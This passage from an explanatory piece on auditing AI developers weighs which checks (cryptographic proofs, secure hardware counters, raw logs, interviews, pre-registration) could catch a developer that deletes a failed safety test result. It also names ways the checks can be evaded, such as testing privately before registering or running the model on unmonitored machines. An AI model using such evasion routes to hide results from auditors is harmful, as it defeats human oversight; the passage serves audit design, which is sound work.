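| Fingerprints, secure hardware or proofs | No. All 19 results are genuine in both cases |
| Repeating the reported tests | No. Both models should pass again |
| New tests by the auditor | They may expose the dishonest developer's model, but not the deletion |
| Computing and cloud bills | Almost certainly not. One test uses too little |
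| Surprise request for raw logs | Yes, if it covers the missing test and a trace survives |
| Separate interviews or a whistleblower | Yes, if someone who knows about the test speaks |
| Signed attestation | Not by itself. Both sign, but one has now lied |

The proofs cannot reveal a deleted answer, however strong the cryptography is. Each one establishes only that a reported answer came from a particular model. If the auditor initially sees a 10 per cent chance that a result is missing, that estimate should still be 10 per cent after all 19 proofs pass, because they would pass whether or not a result was missing.

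New tests are valuable for a different reason. Like the drive on ordinary roads, they could reveal a dangerous fault without the developer's help. But the honest developer's 19 tests might have missed the same fault in its own model. Finding the fault in both models would be important, but it wouldn't show the auditor which company had hidden a result.

Logs and interviews work better, though neither is certain to work. If the auditor requests complete logs for 9 random days out of 90, the detection probability q is only 10 per cent. The auditor would do better to request the scheduler's original list of every job over the 90 days, which is short enough to read, and then look into any test without a reported result. If each employee who knows about the failure independently has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning it in an interview, the auditor has a 66 per cent chance of hearing about it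 when three employees know, but only a 30 per cent chance when one does.

The auditor could also make omissions visible by requiring the developer to register each test with an outside body before running it, and later to report a result for every registered test. A dishonest developer could get around this by trying its tests in private and registering only those that its agents had already passed. Secure hardware could make that harder by counting every answer the model gives. If the count were 20,000 and the reported tests accounted for 19,000, the developer would have to explain the other 1,000.

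But counters cover only the machines that have them. If the developer copied the model to another computer and ran the test there for an afternoon, neither the register nor the counters would show it. The auditor's best chance of finding out would be to hear about it from an employee who saw it happen.
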